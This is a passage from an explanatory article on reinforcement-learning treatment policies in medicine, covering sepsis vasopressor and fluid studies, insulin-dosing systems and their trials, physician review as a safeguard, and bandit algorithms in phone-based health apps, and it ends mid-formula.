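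This is better, but it introduces a different error. If blood pressure collapses at 14:00 and the nurse raises the dose at 14:10, the state contains no sign of the collapse, as in the earlier insulin example. With four-hour intervals, researchers have to accept one error or the other, though shorter intervals reduce both.

Ten of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used only four-hour time steps. One that tried both four-hour and one-hour steps found that the shorter steps changed the learned policy considerably. Sun and Tang therefore compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, training each policy with batch-constrained Q-learning. Policies with different step sizes aren't directly comparable, so they translated each policy's actions to fit the other step sizes and evaluated every policy on all four versions of the data.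 This gave 16 results for each way of modelling the doctors' choices.

The study concluded that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall, provided that the model of the doctors' choices stayed fixed during training. Any advantage over doctors is much less clear. About 94.1% of the patients survived under their doctors' care. In the 16 results for the more stable method, estimated survival ranged from 91.4% to 97.6%, and six of the estimates were below the doctors' figure. Only one had a 95% interval entirely above that figure, by just 0.03 percentage points. The highest estimate, 97.6%, had the smallest effective sample size, equivalent to about 26 patients out of roughly 2,750.

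Shorter steps make this last problem worse. One-hour steps describe treatment most accurately, but they give a policy four times as many chances to disagree with the doctors as four-hour steps do. They therefore leave the least evidence for judging the policy, with effective sample sizes of 26 to 50, compared with 144 to 163 for four-hour steps.

### When to add vasopressin

Later researchers also asked a smaller question. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the source of the vasopressin result discussed earlier, studied patients with septic shock who were already on norepinephrine. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the algorithm decided only whether to start vasopressin, a hormone that also tightens the blood vessels. Guidelines suggest vasopressin as the second drug when norepinephrine isn't enough, but give little firm advice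 on timing.

Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the algorithm on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They then tested the resulting rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The table compares the rule with what doctors did at those 227 hospitals. The figures below the first row are medians at the time vasopressin started.

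| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who start vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA organ-failure score | 9 | 7 |
| Blood lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

For our 70-kilogram patient, the doses come to about 26 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute for doctors and 14 for the rule. The largest difference is in who gets vasopressin at all, since the rule would give it to about 6,500 patients whose doctors never did. News reports described the finding as a case for earlier vasopressin, but the one-hour gap doesn't show how much sooner any particular patient would get it, because the two columns describe different groups of patients.

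The reward may have favored vasopressin. It combined deaths in hospital with lactate, blood pressure, the SOFA score and the norepinephrine dose. Earlier trials had shown that vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine, so starting it could improve the reward even if the patient's chance of survival stayed the same. The reward also had no separate term for lost blood supply to the fingers or gut, which matters because vasopressin constricts blood vessels and the rule would nearly triple its use.

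Weighted importance sampling estimated a 31-point reward advantage for the rule in the outside hospitals, with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. In the 628 California patients, the estimated advantage was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129. Kalimouttou and colleagues also found that the adjusted odds of death were 19% lower when a doctor's choice in a given hour matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the patients in the outside hospitals died. If following the rule caused a reduction of that size in the odds of death, it would prevent roughly five deaths per 100 patients, a major advance in treating septic shock.

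### Agreeing with a rule and being assigned to it

That odds ratio compares patients whose doctors happened to act as the rule would have with patients whose doctors didn't. OVISS didn't assign patients to the rule at random, as a randomised trial would, so whatever led doctors to act that way may also have helped their patients survive.

Suppose vasopressin has no effect on survival. Half the patients have attentive medical teams, and 35% of these patients die. The other half have overstretched teams, and 45% of these patients die. Attentive teams notice trouble early, so their treatment agrees with the rule in 75% of cases, compared with 25% for overstretched teams. As a result, 37.5% of patients whose treatment agrees with the rule die, compared with 42.5% of the others. The difference between the teams alone produces an odds ratio of 0.81, the same as in OVISS.

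Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier vasopressin may reflect closer attention to the patient. They adjusted for many measurements and weighted the data to account for changes over time, but they had no record of where the infection was or how soon doctors removed its source. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that records also omit the influence of clinicians' overall impression of the patient, and recommends treating most results of this kind as hypotheses.

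They ran several checks for confounding, with mixed results:

- The E-value was 1.46 for the whole effect. By the same formula, about 1.27 would be enough to make the interval include no effect.
- They added characteristics of the hospital and the intensive care unit to the analysis. In the Pittsburgh hospitals, which supplied most of the outside patients, the odds ratio was then 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01.
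- They tested whether agreement predicted something it shouldn't affect, namely whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour. It didn't (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). But attentive care would presumably prevent deaths in odd and even hours alike, so the study could pass this check even if attentive care explained the entire result.
- They also tested a crude rule of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began. Agreement with it showed no benefit (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This check is more informative, because if prompt teams simply had better results, a crude early rule might have looked good too.

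The result was also sensitive to design choices. When Kalimouttou and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval included no effect. The result also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or weighted every part of the reward equally. Each change produces a somewhat different rule, so these runs don't directly contradict the main one, but a hospital would still want to know why the benefit depends on the length of the time step.

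In CHEST Physician, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah argues that OVISS shows better outcomes when vasopressin starts earlier, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning decides better than clinicians. She is right about reinforcement learning, but her claim about timing goes further than the data, because the study shows only an association and doesn't separate starting earlier from treating more people. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

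### Moving a rule to another hospital

Testing on 227 outside hospitals is a strength of OVISS, since most sepsis policies come from one database. Doctors gave vasopressin to almost half of the patients in the Boston hospital, but to 20% in a group of 208 hospitals across the country. The rule recommended it for 87 to 89% of patients everywhere, so adopting it would change practice much more in some places than in others. Under the rule, Boston patients would also have started the drug slightly later, at a median of five hours instead of four.

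Some of the differences may come from the records. When shock began, 57% of the Pittsburgh patients were on mechanical ventilation, compared with only 1% of the Boston patients. Illness alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the databases probably defined or recorded ventilation differently. The rule uses organ support as an input, so two similar patients could have quite different inputs.

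Emergency departments differ even more from the training data. A policy learned in intensive care was trained mostly on patients sick enough to need intensive care, often after hours of treatment. Patients with sepsis also differ greatly between datasets. In Sun and Tang's data 5.9% of patients died, compared with 28 to 43% in the external OVISS datasets. A dose that is reasonable for one group may be wrong for another.

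### Trials of vasopressin

Before OVISS, two randomised trials had compared vasopressin with norepinephrine. VASST (2008) assigned patients with septic shock to an infusion of one drug or the other. VANISH (2016) compared them early in the illness and focused on kidney failure. Vasopressin did not clearly improve the main outcome in either trial.

Kalimouttou and colleagues see some support for their rule in VASST, because patients with less severe shock appeared to benefit from vasopressin. But the p-value for the difference in the drug's effect between the milder and more severe groups was 0.10, meaning a difference at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the drug worked equally well in both.

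VASST and VANISH tested which drug to give, while OVISS examined when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine and for whom. Treatment that starts vasopressin six hours late can depart from the OVISS rule, and neither trial compared early with late starts as the rule defines them. Kalimouttou and colleagues note that no randomised trial has established the norepinephrine dose at which to add vasopressin. So the trials' results and the rule's apparent success don't contradict each other.

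They are still relevant, because a rule that treats 87% of patients comes close to giving vasopressin to everyone. If that prevented five deaths per 100 patients, a large trial of the drug should be able to show it. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 1,500 patients per group to detect a fall in mortality from 41% to 36% with 80% power.

### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

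Two later trials tested something closer to the AI Clinician's general advice. In CLOVERS, Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues (2023) compared a strategy of restricting fluid and favoring vasopressors with one that used more fluid first. According to Critical Care Reviews, the question was what to do after the first one to three litres. The trial enrolled 1,563 adults at 60 American centres, and outcomes were similar in the two groups. Wesley Self, one of the investigators, told Medical Xpress (2023) that restoring blood pressure quickly may matter more than how doctors do it.

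CLOVERS included patients with systolic pressure as high as 99 mm Hg, some of whom were not in septic shock. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) used stricter criteria in ARISE FLUIDS, a trial at 51 sites in three countries. Patients had to have low blood pressure after at least a litre of fluid, and raised lactate. The investigators randomised 1,000 patients in emergency departments, typically about two hours after arrival, and analysed 963.

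In one group, doctors stopped giving large volumes of fluid and started a vasopressor immediately, with small extra doses of fluid if needed. In the other, they continued fluids, giving as much as another litre in the first hour, and added a vasopressor if fluid wasn't enough. They followed these plans for six to 24 hours.

| | Early vasopressors | More fluid first |
|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in the next 24 hours | 1.14 litres | 2.25 litres |
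| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median time to vasopressor | 0.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Died by day 90 | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The treatments clearly differed, but the main outcome, days alive and out of hospital, was the same. The relative risk of death with early vasopressors was 1.14 (interval 0.85 to 1.54). Relative to the fluid group's death rate, that range runs from about two fewer deaths per 100 patients to about eight more. The trial therefore rules out a large survival benefit from early vasopressors, but not a small one.

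Patients on early vasopressors had much less fluid in the lungs, though Peake and colleagues warn that doctors who knew which treatment a patient was getting may have reported this complication unevenly. More of the early-vasopressor patients went to intensive care (76.5% against 67.8%), which matters where beds are scarce. In a statement from MRINZ, the research institute that coordinated the trial in New Zealand, investigator Peter Jones concluded that clinicians can use either approach, depending on the patient.

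Neither CLOVERS nor ARISE FLUIDS tested the AI Clinician, which recommended fluid and vasopressor doses for each patient every four hours in intensive care. The trials compared two general strategies at the start of treatment, and doctors in both ARISE FLUIDS groups adjusted the doses themselves. Many patients in the fluid group also received vasopressors within a couple of hours, so the comparison was between two sensible versions of ordinary care.

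Two strategies can have the same death rate in a trial even though choosing between them for each patient would save lives. Suppose half of patients have a 10% risk of death with fluid first and 20% with early vasopressors, and the risks are reversed for the other half. Each strategy would have a 15% death rate in a trial, but a policy that correctly matched each patient to the safer strategy would lower it to 10%.

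ARISE FLUIDS found little sign of such a split. The effect on days alive and out of hospital didn't differ meaningfully by age, sex, lactate, severity of illness, source of infection or the amount of fluid already given. These comparisons were exploratory and imprecise, and because they looked at one characteristic at a time, they would miss patterns that a policy could find by combining dozens of measurements. But the claim that a learned policy can find these patients now needs evidence. The trials do count against the simplest reading of the AI Clinician's results, that most patients with sepsis would live longer if doctors gave less fluid and more vasopressor.

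### An alert that randomises the timing

CASPER-Pilot, a pilot study at the Cleveland Clinic, comes closer to the question OVISS raised. It uses the hospital's electronic record system to randomise patients with septic shock who are on norepinephrine. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, an alert prompts the clinician to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is between 10 and 20 micrograms a minute in one group, and between 20 and 35 in the other.

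For a 70-kilogram patient, the OVISS rule's median of 14 falls in the early range and the doctors' median of 26 falls in the later one. The match is approximate because the OVISS rule also uses the time since shock began, organ failure, lactate and other measurements. CASPER tests a single threshold that people chose, not a learned policy. It would show whether an earlier prompt helps, but not whether the OVISS rule picks the right patients.

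The study randomises the alert, and the clinician still decides whether to give the drug. If clinicians often ignore the early alert, or start vasopressin before the later one appears, the two groups will receive similar treatment and any effect will be hard to detect. The pilot's main aim is therefore to test whether the alerts produce two groups that start vasopressin at different doses. It plans to enrol 300 patients, 150 in each group, which would give it only about a one in seven chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 41% to 36%.

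WhichTrial says the study *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* started in April 2025 and estimates that it will finish in May 2026. DecenTrialz still listed it as recruiting in March 2026, and the investigators have posted no results in the registry.

If the alerts work, investigators could use the same system to test the OVISS rule itself. They would show clinicians the rule's recommendations for a randomly chosen half of patients, then compare deaths between the two groups, including patients whose clinicians ignored the advice. Randomisation would spread the attentive and overstretched teams across both groups.

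## What happened when policies learned from records were used on patients?

Very few learned policies have reached a trial like the one suggested above for the OVISS rule. Most of the 50 offline studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed used intensive-care records, but all three prospective human trials among them took place outside intensive care. These trials, which involved 36 patients in total, tested insulin doses on a diabetes ward, electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and exercises for men recovering from prostate surgery.

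Zhao describes the route from a historical result to routine use as an "evidence ladder" with six rungs:

| Rung | What researchers have to establish |
|---|---|
| Formulation | The states, treatments and rewards make clinical sense |
| Identification | The records can support a comparison between treatments |
| Estimation | The policy appears better than current care, allowing for uncertainty |
| Stress testing | The result survives plausible changes in patients, practice and assumptions |
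| Prospective study | The policy helps when clinicians use it |
| Lifecycle | It goes on helping after a hospital adopts it |

None of the sepsis policies discussed so far has gone beyond the fourth rung. An early step on the fifth is a *silent trial*, in which the policy runs on current patients' data but clinicians don't see its advice. For our patient with septic shock, a silent system might calculate a norepinephrine dose at hour 8 and store it. Investigators could then check whether the laboratory results had arrived in time, whether the dose was within a safe range, and how often the system's advice differed from the doctors' decisions. These checks can reveal faults that are hard to see in historical data. For example, a blood test may be recorded at the time the nurse drew the sample, although the result reached the doctor an hour later.

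A silent trial can't show whether the advice helps, because someone would have to follow it, and in a silent trial nobody does. If the system would have doubled the dose but the doctor didn't change it, the outcome under the doubled dose remains unknown, just as it does in old records.

### An insulin policy reaches the ward

The insulin system, RL-DITR, went through most of these steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues developed it from 119,941 days of treatment records for 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023).

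RL-DITR has two parts. A patient model takes a patient's history, with each day divided into seven periods around meals and bedtime, and predicts how glucose will respond to insulin. A policy model then learns by trying doses of 1 to 40 units on the patient model. The reward favors glucose in the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L, and any reading below that range gets the lowest possible score. Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

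$$L = L_{\text{records}} + \varepsilon_1 L_{\text{simulated}} + \varepsilon_2 L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The first term makes recorded doses more likely if good glucose readings followed them. The second does the same for doses tried on the patient model. The third penalizes the policy for moving away from the dose the clinician gave, so RL-DITR stays close to the records, like the offline methods described earlier.

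It needs that restraint because the patient model isn't very precise. Its glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L in one set of test patients and 2.28 in another. If the model predicts a safe 5.5, an error of 2.13 could mean the real reading is 3.4, which is too low.

The early evaluations mostly measured agreement with doctors. In the historical data, RL-DITR's doses differed from the clinicians' by an average of 1.10 units. Patients whose actual dose was close to the recommended one also had the best glucose control, but Gottesman and colleagues had found that even random recommendations can produce a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues then asked a panel of three specialists to choose doses for 40 patients without knowing what anyone else had recommended. RL-DITR's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 0.95 for senior physicians, 1.27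 for intermediate ones and 1.46 for junior ones. For patients at another hospital, the panel preferred RL-DITR's plan to the treating physician's in about 65% of comparisons. These results are encouraging, but they reflect specialists' opinions of the doses, and no patient had yet been treated on RL-DITR's recommendations.

In 2022 Wang and colleagues used RL-DITR's advice to treat 16 inpatients for up to five days. A physician reviewed the recommendations twice a day and could reject them. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below the range hardly changed (1.2% to 1.3%), and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose.

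The trial had no control group, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control. They ate standard meals, and staff measured their glucose seven times a day. Most would probably have improved with any competent adjustment of their insulin.

### A randomised trial of a different algorithm

At about the same time, the same hospital led a randomised trial of AI insulin advice, involving several of the same researchers. It tested a different system, iNCDSS, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, so it wasn't the larger trial that RL-DITR needed. According to the trial's *Study protocol*, iNCDSS was designed to "mimic" the way senior endocrinologists adjust insulin. It uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. The algorithm learns to predict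 the dose a doctor would give, with no reward based on what happens to the patient afterwards.

iNCDSS had already been through a small trial of its own, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*. That makes a rough comparison possible:

| | RL-DITR | iNCDSS |
|---|---|---|
| How it learned | Reinforcement learning and imitation | Imitation only |
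| Patients in the records | 12,981 | 3,275 |
| Patients in the trial without a control group | 16 | 23 |
| Length of treatment | Up to 5 days | About 7 days |
| Average glucose, first and last 24 hours (mmol/L) | 11.1 and 8.6 | 11.3 and 7.9 |
| Recommendations that physicians accepted | 90.2% | 97.8% |

Glucose fell at least as much with the system that only imitated doctors as with RL-DITR, so the two trials give no reason to credit RL-DITR's result to reinforcement learning. They also don't show that imitation is better, because they were small and separate, and one lasted longer.

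Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) report the randomised trial in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. They enrolled 149 people with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals. For five days, 75 patients received doses based on iNCDSS's advice, which physicians reviewed on their morning rounds. The other 74 received doses chosen by senior endocrinologists with more than ten years of experience. Every patient wore a glucose sensor, but the physicians didn't use its readings to choose doses.

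Patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the physician group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to call iNCDSS *non-inferior*, meaning not unacceptably worse, if the interval excluded a loss of six points or more, which is about 86 minutes a day. The largest loss in the interval was 2.7 points, or about 39 minutes a day, so iNCDSS met this criterion. The interval also included zero, so the trial didn't show that iNCDSS was better than the endocrinologists.

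The system was built to copy senior endocrinologists, so doing about as well as they do is a success. It could be very useful in a hospital that has none. But Ying and colleagues ran the trial on specialist wards and excluded patients with severe infections, severe heart, liver or kidney disease, or planned surgery. They acknowledge that the results may not apply to patients whose glucose is high because of acute illness or steroid treatment. The insulin needs of those patients are likely to be the hardest to predict.

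Neither policy appears to have been updated during its trial. Wang and colleagues trained theirs, which they call "version 1.0", before the trial. The iNCDSS protocol describes a model built from records that end in 2018 and makes no provision for updating it during the trial.

### What a trial without severe events can rule out

Neither RL-DITR's 16 patients nor the 75 in the iNCDSS group had a severe episode of low glucose, which the investigators defined as a reading under 2.2 mmol/L or an episode in which the patient needed someone else's help. That is reassuring, but a small trial can easily miss an uncommon harm. If the true risk is $p$ per patient, the chance that none of $n$ patients has an event is $(1-p)^n$. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no events is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

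$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Patients treated without an event | Highest compatible risk (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So even if RL-DITR caused a severe episode in one patient in six, its trial would still have had a 5% chance of recording none. For iNCDSS the corresponding rate is about one in 26. There is reason to think the risks are lower than that, because insulin is a familiar drug and the doses were close to what doctors would have given anyway. But this reassurance comes from what doctors already know about insulin, and the trials add little to it. Doctors would have no such knowledge to rely on if a policy used a drug in an unfamiliar way.

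None of the 74 patients in the physician group had a severe episode either, so the trial can't show which approach is safer with respect to severe episodes. Milder events are more informative because they are more common. Glucose was slightly low (3.0 to 3.9 mmol/L) for 3.3% of the time with iNCDSS and 3.1% with the physicians. The interval for the difference is −1.3 to 1.8 percentage points, which rules out an average increase of more than about 26 minutes a day with iNCDSS.

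The problem is worse for vasopressors. If 0.25% of patients lose blood supply to their limbs, the figure given earlier, investigators would expect about three cases in 1,200 patients even if a learned policy did no extra harm, so they would need a control group to tell whether the policy had raised the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 0.5%, they would need about 9,400 patients in each group. A trial large enough to show that a policy saves lives could still be much too small to show that it doesn't cause more patients to lose their hands or feet.

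### Brain stimulation and recovery after surgery

The other two trials in Frost and colleagues' review were also small, and both were less purely offline than the label suggests.

Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, tested learned controllers on four patients with electrodes implanted in the brain. Approved devices stimulate at a constant strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects such as impaired speech. The learned controllers instead adjusted the strength in real time, in response to a pattern of electrical activity associated with the disease. In tests at monthly clinic visits, they used significantly less energy than constant stimulation and controlled symptoms about as well, as measured by movement tests, a smartwatch that recorded tremor, and the patients' own ratings.

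They tested controllers and collected data at each visit rather than relying on records of ordinary care. Between visits they trained new controllers on all the data so far, ranked them with off-policy evaluation, and chose the most promising for the next visit. Their method also allows deliberate exploration early on, using a controller that picks random strengths within a set range so that the data cover more possibilities. Each controller stayed fixed while it ran, but its results helped train later ones. Over several months this amounts to the slow form of online learning described at the start.

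Gao and colleagues found that their off-policy estimates ranked the controllers accurately, although such estimates do badly in sepsis. The difference may be partly because a known program chose most of the stimulation from signals that the device recorded, which leaves much less room for hidden confounding than hospital records do. The controllers also got feedback from the brain within the same session. But four patients are too few to show how often such a controller would fail.

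The trial after prostate surgery tested a phone-based system that adjusts pelvic-floor exercises, drinking and toilet schedules for men with urinary incontinence. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, developed it from the bladder diaries of 150 patients and then gave it to 16 others for three months. A typical decision was whether to add 15 minutes of exercise. The median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four. But incontinence after this operation often lasts only three to 12 months, so some of the men would have improved anyway. The trial had no control group, and Fan and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

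In this system, a policy was rewarded when patients kept to the program and stayed engaged with it, and penalized for abrupt changes. It wasn't directly rewarded for better bladder control, so it could score well by setting exercises that patients were happy to do but that didn't help them much.

Fan and colleagues write that the algorithm learned entirely from past data, "without real-time exploration in patients", but also that it occasionally picks an option other than the one with the best estimate, to avoid becoming too rigid. If the estimates never change during use, a patient who gets the apparently inferior option bears the risk of exploration while the algorithm learns nothing from it. The risk is trivial with pelvic-floor exercises, but the same design would be hard to defend in a vasopressor policy. Anyone approving a supposedly offline system should therefore ask whether it ever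 chooses treatments at random, as well as whether it updates itself.

### Is a doctor's approval a real safeguard?

In both insulin trials, a physician could reject any dose. In the randomised trial, physicians accepted 752 of iNCDSS's 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. Ying and colleagues see this as a sign that the system is useful. It could also mean that the physicians had stopped checking carefully, in which case their power to reject doses gave patients less protection.

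The acceptance rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose eight of the 760 recommendations were unsafe. Careful physicians would reject only those eight. Inattentive physicians might reject one of them and seven good recommendations for unrelated reasons. Both groups would accept 98.9% of the advice, but the inattentive physicians would have accepted seven unsafe recommendations. To tell the groups apart, investigators would have to know which recommendations were unsafe. They could do this in simulated cases by mixing dangerous doses with sensible ones and measuring how often physicians reject each kind.

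Some evidence suggests that the advice was good. In Chen and colleagues' test data, iNCDSS's doses differed from the recorded ones by 6.9% on average, which is less than one unit on a ten-unit dose. Endocrinologists would have little reason to object to a dose so close to their own. The lack of severe episodes also suggests that large overdoses were rare, either because the system avoided them or because the physicians caught them.

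Physicians may also be deferring to the systems. Zhao warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The ten physicians who completed Ying and colleagues' questionnaire gave iNCDSS 4.2 out of 5 for saving time, and they may save some of that time by no longer working out each dose independently. In an earlier test of RL-DITR on the ward, physicians found about 70% of its plans acceptable at first and adopted 77.5% at a second review at least two weeks later. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. But growing trust protects patients only if it comes from good advice, and it could have come from familiarity alone.

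Doctors' approval is also likely to protect patients least where hospitals would most want the system's help. An endocrinologist can compare a recommended dose with the one they would have chosen, but junior doctors and those outside the specialty are less able to do this. Wang and colleagues suggest that RL-DITR could be especially useful to these doctors. Neither trial shows how often they would catch a bad dose.

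Doctors can easily reject a tenfold overdose, but it is harder for them to check a policy that aims to do better than they do. The OVISS rule would start vasopressin in 87% of patients instead of 31%, and no single recommendation to start it looks like a mistake. If doctors reject the advice whenever it differs from their usual practice, patients get roughly the care they would have had anyway. If doctors accept it because it seems plausible, only a comparison of outcomes can protect patients from a policy that is plausible but wrong.

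The iNCDSS protocol had another safeguard. If a patient's glucose went above 20.0 mmol/L or below 3.0 mmol/L, two independent senior physicians reviewed the system's advice. If they disagreed with it, the patient left the study and returned to ordinary care. This safeguard works even if the physician approved the dose without much thought, but only after the patient's glucose has become dangerous. It suits insulin because glucose readings arrive quickly and doctors can usually correct a bad one. It is less suited to treatments that can cut off the blood supply to a patient's fingers, because that harm may be irreversible.

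Zhao recommends that studies record how the system presented its advice, how long clinicians took to respond, and how they could override it. Response times would be particularly useful, because a physician who approves a full day of insulin doses in two seconds probably hasn't checked them. The analysis should also keep patients in their assigned group when a doctor overrides the advice. Excluding them might remove the cases in which the policy was about to do harm, which would make the policy look safer than it is.

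### When the algorithm gives the dose itself

Many people with diabetes already let an algorithm control their insulin without approving each dose. In *automated insulin delivery*, a sensor measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates how much insulin is needed, and a pump delivers it. Users of a *hybrid* system still have to enter their meals, which a *fully closed-loop* system doesn't require.

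The evidence for these devices is much stronger than the evidence for any of the learned policies above. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Kitsios and Trakatelli, 2026) describes a 13-week trial that randomly assigned 319 people to a hybrid system or to their usual insulin treatment. Time in the target range rose from 48% to 64% with the automated system, and from 51% to 52% without it. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (interval 11 to 17), or more than three hours a day. One patient using the system had a severe episode of low glucose.

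Fully closed-loop systems have also done well. In a trial of 28 adults, time in range was 66.3% with the automated system and 32.3% with conventional insulin. In a trial of 26 people on dialysis, the figures were 52.8% and 37.7%. One dialysis patient had a severe episode of low glucose during the closed-loop period, but the algorithm wasn't running at the time.

These gains are far larger than the 2.7 points in the iNCDSS trial, but the comparison isn't fair. The pump trials mostly compared automation with people managing their own insulin in daily life, while the iNCDSS trial compared the system with senior endocrinologists who adjusted doses every day in hospital.

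Most of these controllers don't use reinforcement learning. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) refers to *model predictive control* as the conventional method. This kind of controller uses equations for how insulin and food affect glucose to predict glucose levels over the next few hours at different insulin rates. It picks the rate that best keeps glucose near the target, delivers insulin at that rate for a few minutes, then repeats the calculation with a new reading. Engineers can inspect the equations and the target.

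Rodrigues and colleagues describe AIDANET, a closed-loop insulin system in which a small neural network replaces the usual controller. The network reproduces the original controller's decisions using about one three-hundredth of the memory. In a retrospective check, 99% of its small doses were within about 0.03 units of the original's, and there were no differences when glucose was below 3.9 mmol/L. Six adults with type 1 diabetes then used the system for a week. This network also learned by imitation, but it imitated a program that the developers could run on any input. They could therefore check the copy in situations no patient had yet been in, which is impossible when a network imitates doctors' decisions in old hospital records.

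Several features of diabetes care made it reasonable to let an algorithm set insulin doses. Feedback is usually fast enough to correct a wrong dose, and developers could test algorithms in the UVA/Padova simulator and discard dangerous ones before trying them on patients. A pump can also have hard limits that apply whatever the algorithm calculates, such as a maximum dose and a rule that stops the insulin when glucose is low or falling quickly, so safety doesn't depend on a person noticing every bad recommendation.

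Part of sepsis care resembles this. A line in an artery can measure blood pressure continuously, so an algorithm could adjust norepinephrine to hold the mean pressure at 65 mm Hg, with a maximum dose and an alarm. The algorithm would get quick feedback on whether the pressure had reached 65, but not timely feedback on whether 65 was the right target for that patient, whether another half litre of fluid would have been better, or whether the drug was cutting off the blood supply to a foot. Learned sepsis policies are meant to improve these choices of target, fluid and dose, and it isn't clear where the hard limits on those choices should be.

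## Where have algorithms already learned on patients?

In every trial described so far except the brain-stimulation study, the policy stayed the same while patients were using it. The brain-stimulation study trained new controllers between visits. Algorithms have also learned on patients in phone-based programs, where they learn when to remind people to walk or brush their teeth, and in adaptive trials, where a statistical rule changes patients' chances of being assigned each treatment as results arrive. Some of these adaptive trials include patients who are close to death.

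No published trial appears to have let a reinforcement learning algorithm update its policy while in use on intensive care patients. Zhao notes that a phone app can randomise people at a pace that would be unethical for a high-risk treatment.

### How a bandit algorithm learns

Most of the phone-based systems use a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that chooses an option based on the person's current situation (the context) and observes a response soon afterwards. It treats each decision as a separate problem and doesn't work out how today's choice will change the person's condition next week, so it needs much less data than full reinforcement learning.

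A common way for a bandit to explore is *Thompson sampling*:

1. For each option, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over how good that option might be, given the data so far.
2. When a decision is due, it draws one value at random from each distribution.
3. It chooses the option with the highest draw.
4. It records the response and updates the distribution for that option.

The algorithm therefore chooses each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best. In the earlier invented example, estimated survival was 70% with a vasopressor, based on 2,000 patients, and 66% with fluid, based on 30. With so few patients on fluid, there is still about a 32% chance that fluid is better, so Thompson sampling would give it to about 32% of patients. If 300 more patients received fluid and 74% of them survived, that chance would rise to about 89%, and most patients would then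 get fluid.

Nearly a third of patients initially get the treatment that looks worse, but hardly anyone would object to this when the choice is whether to send a reminder.

### Reminders to walk and to brush

HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short bursts of physical activity. According to *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), the first version didn't learn. It sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 30% at five times each day to 37 inactive but healthy adults over 42 days. Randomizing the suggestions avoided the confounding that affects hospital records, and the developers used the data to design a learning algorithm. In the second version, which ran for 90 days in people with mildly raised blood pressure, this algorithm decided at each of the five daily times whether to send a suggestion. *Personalized HeartSteps* describes this trial while it was still running, so it doesn't show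 whether the algorithm made people more active. Gazi and colleagues count four deployments so far, with a redesign between them. The latest was in adults with obesity.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system, Oralytics, more fully. Oralytics consists of an electric toothbrush that records brushing and an app that sends encouraging messages. The trial enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024, each for 70 days. Before each morning and evening brushing, the algorithm decided whether to send a message, for a total of 140 decisions per patient.

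It used a version of Thompson sampling. In the standard form, the probability of sending a message is

$$\pi = P\left(f(s)^\top \beta > 0 \mid \text{data so far}\right)$$

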